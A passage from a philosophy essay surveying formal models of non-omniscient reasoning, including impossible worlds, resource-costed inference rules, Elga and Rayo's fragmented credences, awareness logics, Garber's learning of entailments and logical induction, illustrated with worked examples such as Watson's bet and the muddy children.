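So there are no subtly impossible worlds of this kind. Someone who rules out every easily refutable world is left with only the possible worlds, and is therefore omniscient again.

We could avoid the proof by allowing worlds that leave some sentences undecided. Such a world might make it true that it is raining and that the streets are wet if it is raining, but leave open whether the streets are wet. But if a competent reasoner believes every easy consequence of her beliefs, then she also believes the easy consequences of those, and so on until she believes the hard ones. The problem resembles the puzzle about heaps, in which removing one grain never seems to matter. Jago builds on this resemblance. He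 accepts that people miss some easy consequences of what they know, but holds that it is never determinate which ones they miss.

### Charging for each step

Bjerring and Mattias Skipper instead require that a competent reasoner be able to reach the easy consequences of her beliefs in a few steps of reasoning, though she needn't already believe them. Their logic can express that she believes a conclusion after a given number of steps. If one conclusion is a step from her premises and a second is a step from the first, the second is two steps from her premises. Because steps add up in this way, a million-line proof still takes a million steps, and the collapse that Bjerring discovered doesn't happen.

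Solaki (2022), in *The Effort of Reasoning*, objects that a limit on how many steps a person can take is arbitrary and treats all steps alike. Psychologists have found, for example, that modus tollens is harder than modus ponens. Solaki, Berto and Smets, in *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking*, therefore specify how much time, memory and other resources each rule takes to apply. They combine this with impossible worlds, ranked by how plausible the person finds them, and she believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones.

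In their example, Jill is considering surgery. She believes that 90% of patients survive the first month, that if 90% survive, the surgery is safe, and that if 90% survive, 10% die. She has concluded that the surgery is safe, but not that 10% die. So the world she finds most plausible is an impossible one in which her premises are true but the sentence about deaths is missing. She has 15 units of time and 9 of memory, and each use of modus ponens takes 3 units of time and 2 of memory. When she applies the rule to the conditional about deaths, her most plausible world becomes one in which 10% die. She then has 12 units of time and 7 of memory, enough memory for three more steps. Applying the rule to the conditional about safety would use the same time and memory but teach her nothing, since she already believes the surgery is safe.

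This model also allows for Harman's point that a reasoner may give up a premise. Suppose the world that the woman at the window finds most plausible is an impossible one in which it rained, rain means wet streets, and the streets are dry. If she applies modus ponens there, she concludes that the streets are wet, which contradicts that world. She then drops it and turns to the next most plausible one. If that is world 2 in the table, where it rained and the streets are dry, she gives up the conditional. If it is world 4, she gives up the belief that it rained. Her ranking of the worlds determines which premise she gives up, but the model doesn't explain how she should arrive at that ranking.

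Solaki's later example shows how the costs can stop someone just short of a conclusion. Two children both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either knows if she is. The second child says no. The first child can now work out that she is muddy herself:

1. She knows that if she were clean, the other child would not have said no, because that child would have seen a clean forehead and realised that the mud was on her own.
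2. Turning this round, she infers that if the other child said no, she herself is muddy. This costs her 5 units of time and 2 of memory.
3. The other child did say no, so by modus ponens she is muddy. This would cost 2 of each.

If she starts with 5 units of time and 7 of memory, she runs out of time after the second line and never reaches the third, even though she knows both premises and both rules.

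The example depends on its figures, which Solaki chose for illustration, leaving psychologists to settle the actual values. It also depends on which rules we give the child, since with modus tollens she could get from the first line to the last in one step. But it seems right that a simple, valid step can still be beyond a particular person at a particular moment.

### When it pays to look up the answer

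The assumption of omniscience also affects decisions. Elga and Rayo imagine that Professor Moriarty has given Dr Watson a logic problem that takes experts hours to solve. A bomb will explode unless Watson gives the right answer by noon, which is seconds away. Watson then hears that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach, and obviously Watson may look at it.

Standard decision theory can't explain why. On this theory, people should choose the option with the greatest expected value, calculated from their credences, which must obey the laws of probability. Suppose the answer is either yes or no. If Watson's credence in each were 0.5, a guess would give him an even chance of survival, and the note would be worth almost anything to him. But the solution is a logical truth, so the theory requires him to be certain of it already. Reading the note would then take a little effort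 and gain him nothing.

If we dropped the laws of probability and let Watson have any credence in each sentence, nothing would be wrong with his being more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. So Elga and Rayo ask whether we could require him to respect only the obvious entailments, where respecting an entailment means being at least as confident of the conclusion as of the premise. We cannot, for the same reason that the subtly impossible worlds failed. If each sentence in a chain obviously entails the next, and he is at least as confident of each sentence as of the one before, then he is at least as confident of the last as of the first, even if nobody could see at a glance that the first entails the last.

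Schechter's view of long deductions suggests a solution that Elga and Rayo don't adopt. If confidence may fall by half a percentage point at each step, it can go from certainty to zero in 200 steps without falling sharply. But the person would then be slightly more confident of some sentences than of their obvious consequences, which still looks like a mistake in the case of the sun and the wind.

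Dropping the laws also makes it unclear what you should do. Suppose one of your options is to press a piano key with a particular finger of your left hand. You could describe that finger as the second from the left or the fourth from the right. If your credences are incoherent, the option may have a different expected value under each description. The same problem arises with evidence, since learning that it is "sunny and windy" might change your credences differently from learning that it is "windy and sunny".

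Elga and Rayo's solution is to give one person several sets of credences, each of which obeys the laws of probability and applies in particular conditions. The puzzled crossword solver has a high credence that D-R-E-A-M-T spells an English word when someone mentions the word, but a low one when she stares at the blank squares. People should act on the credences that apply in their current condition. Since these credences are about possible worlds, logical ignorance is again ignorance about sentences, including how words such as "and" work in them. A competent person must know how these words work in the sentences she is attending to, but not in every sentence at once.

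Thinking then consists in moving one's attention. Moriarty has an associate offer Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

At first Watson thinks the sentence may well be true, so the bet looks attractive. Then he works through the parts:

1. "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is.
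2. "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is.
3. So the whole sentence requires S and W to be true, while its middle part requires that they are not both true.

Each time Watson attends to some of the parts, he gains access to information about how they are connected and conditionalizes on it. In the end his credence in the sentence is zero, and he declines the bet.

The same theory can be used to work out whether he should have thought about the sentence, since thinking is one of his options and has an expected value like any other. If he believes there is an even chance that the sentence will turn out to be a contradiction, and he would otherwise take the bet, then thinking it over has an even chance of saving him £5. It is therefore worth £2.50 to him, less the trouble of doing it. Elga and Rayo accept that he can't weigh up every decision about whether to think, or he would never start.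 This agrees with Cherniak's view that we must select many of our inferences without reasoning about which to make.

The model is still too demanding in some cases and perhaps not demanding enough in others. Dogramaci pointed out to Elga and Rayo that the model requires a poker player who attends only to "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart" to be exactly 16/52 confident that the card is an ace or a heart, since there are four aces, thirteen hearts and one card that is both. We wouldn't call her irrational for missing this. Elga and Rayo reply that a realistic account of what is obvious to people would be too messy to define neatly.

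*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* raises the objection about local omniscience against Elga and Rayo too. If, in one condition, a person has access to the fact that the first sentence of a proof entails the second, and that the second entails the third, then she also has access to the fact that the first entails the third. This doesn't worry me for three sentences, since someone who has both links clearly in mind will usually see the connection. But nobody can keep 200 links in mind at once, and Elga and Rayo's simple model also assumes a perfect memory, so that everything Watson has ever worked out remains available to him. That assumption is much too strong for long proofs.

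### Awareness, logical discoveries and betting

Other models keep the possible worlds and add something to them. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern distinguished implicit knowledge, which includes every consequence of what a person knows, from explicit knowledge. On their definition, a person knows something explicitly if she knows it implicitly and is aware of it, in the sense of having it in mind. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, show why this isn't enough. An exam question asks whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. One student can't work out the answer because she doesn't think of the theorem about exterior angles that she needs. But the answer follows from what she knows, and she is aware of it because the question mentions it, so on Fagin and Halpern's definition she explicitly knows that the angle is 30 degrees.

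Kubono and Tojo's remedy is to treat worlds as indistinguishable to the student if they differ only in matters she isn't aware of. She can't tell the actual world from one in which an intermediate step she isn't aware of is false, and for all she knows in that world, the angle isn't 30 degrees. So she doesn't explicitly know the answer until she is aware of the steps that lead to it. This account describes the student after she has finished thinking, but doesn't explain how thinking made her aware of anything.

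In 1983, Daniel Garber proposed a way for a Bayesian to learn that one claim entails another. Astronomers had known for decades about an oddity in Mercury's orbit when Einstein showed in 1915 that his theory of gravity accounts for it. Since they were already certain of the oddity, conditionalizing on it could not raise their confidence in the theory. But learning that the theory *entails* the oddity could. Garber treats "the theory entails the oddity" as a separate claim, in which a person can have any credence. Suppose she is 0.3 confident in the theory, and thinks there is a 0.8 chance that it entails the oddity if it is true and a 0.4 chance if it is false. Once she sees the derivation, her confidence in the theory rises to 0.24 divided by 0.52, or about 0.46. Garber's reasoner still has to be certain of every truth of simple logic, such as Peirce's law, so his approach can model learning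 from discoveries in physics but not what a logic student learns by proving one of those truths.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a reasoner who is uncertain about logic itself and improves over time. Each day she posts her credences as prices, at which anyone may buy or sell tickets that pay a dollar if a given sentence is true. A separate process keeps proving theorems. A trader is a method of buying and selling that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. Each day we calculate what the trader's holdings would be worth under every assignment of truth and falsehood to the sentences that fits the theorems proved so far. The trader *exploits* the reasoner if the values calculated over all days have a lower limit but no upper limit. The paper requires that no trader exploit the reasoner.

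A single bad price is enough for a Dutch book, but it doesn't violate this condition. If a student prices Peirce's law at 50 cents, a trader who buys that ticket makes only 50 cents. But if a simple program could list an endless series of theorems and she kept pricing each at 50 cents, a trader could buy all the tickets and make unlimited profit. To avoid this, she has to learn to recognise such theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable method satisfies the condition, although it is far too slow to use. They also prove that the method learns to give high prices to theorems in such a series before anyone has proved them individually.

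### When each model lets a reasoner take a step

The models disagree about what stands between a person and a conclusion that follows from her beliefs:

| Model | Why she hasn't got the conclusion yet | What makes it available |
|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker's fragments | Her premises are in separate bodies of belief | She brings them together |
| Belief relative to a question | It doesn't answer any question she has taken up | She takes up a question that it answers |
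| Solaki and colleagues | She hasn't ruled out worlds where the premises hold without it | She has a rule that leads to it and can afford the cost |
| Elga and Rayo | It isn't probable on the credences she is using now | She attends to sentences that connect it with what she believes |
| Kubono and Tojo | She isn't aware of everything it depends on | She becomes aware of it |
| Garber | She isn't sure that her premise entails it | She learns that it does |
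| Logical induction | Her price for it is still too low | Her prices improve over time, with no particular step required |

These theories differ on whether a reasoner could leap from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem. Solaki and colleagues exclude the leap, because no simple rule leads there and every step of the proof would take effort. Stalnaker's theory has no obvious way to exclude it, since a person who somehow brought the right fragments together would arrive at the theorem at once. Logical induction allows confidence in the theorem before there is a proof, which seems right for a mathematician who has seen many similar conjectures turn out true, but that confidence isn't an inference from the axioms.

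Most of the models are kinematic, in Sturgeon's sense. If a blow to the head merged the woman's two fragments, she would end up with the same beliefs as if she had reasoned. Elga and Rayo come closer to describing something she does, because they can assess her choice of where to direct her attention. But once she attends to the right sentences, she simply gains the new information. Solaki and colleagues include the use of particular rules in their model, so they can distinguish two people who reach the same conclusion by different routes, but they don't explain what it takes to follow a rule.

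The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would like a model that drops the assumption that all of a person's information is instantly accessible, without assuming, for example, that people store it as sentences. He isn't sure such a model exists. The difficulty of modelling proofs supports his doubt, because what a person can easily infer seems to depend on how she has represented the problem. Someone who knows that 17 times 23 is 391 has, in one sense, all she needs to know that 391 isn't prime, but she will see this much sooner if she has just done the multiplication than if she is shown only the number 391.
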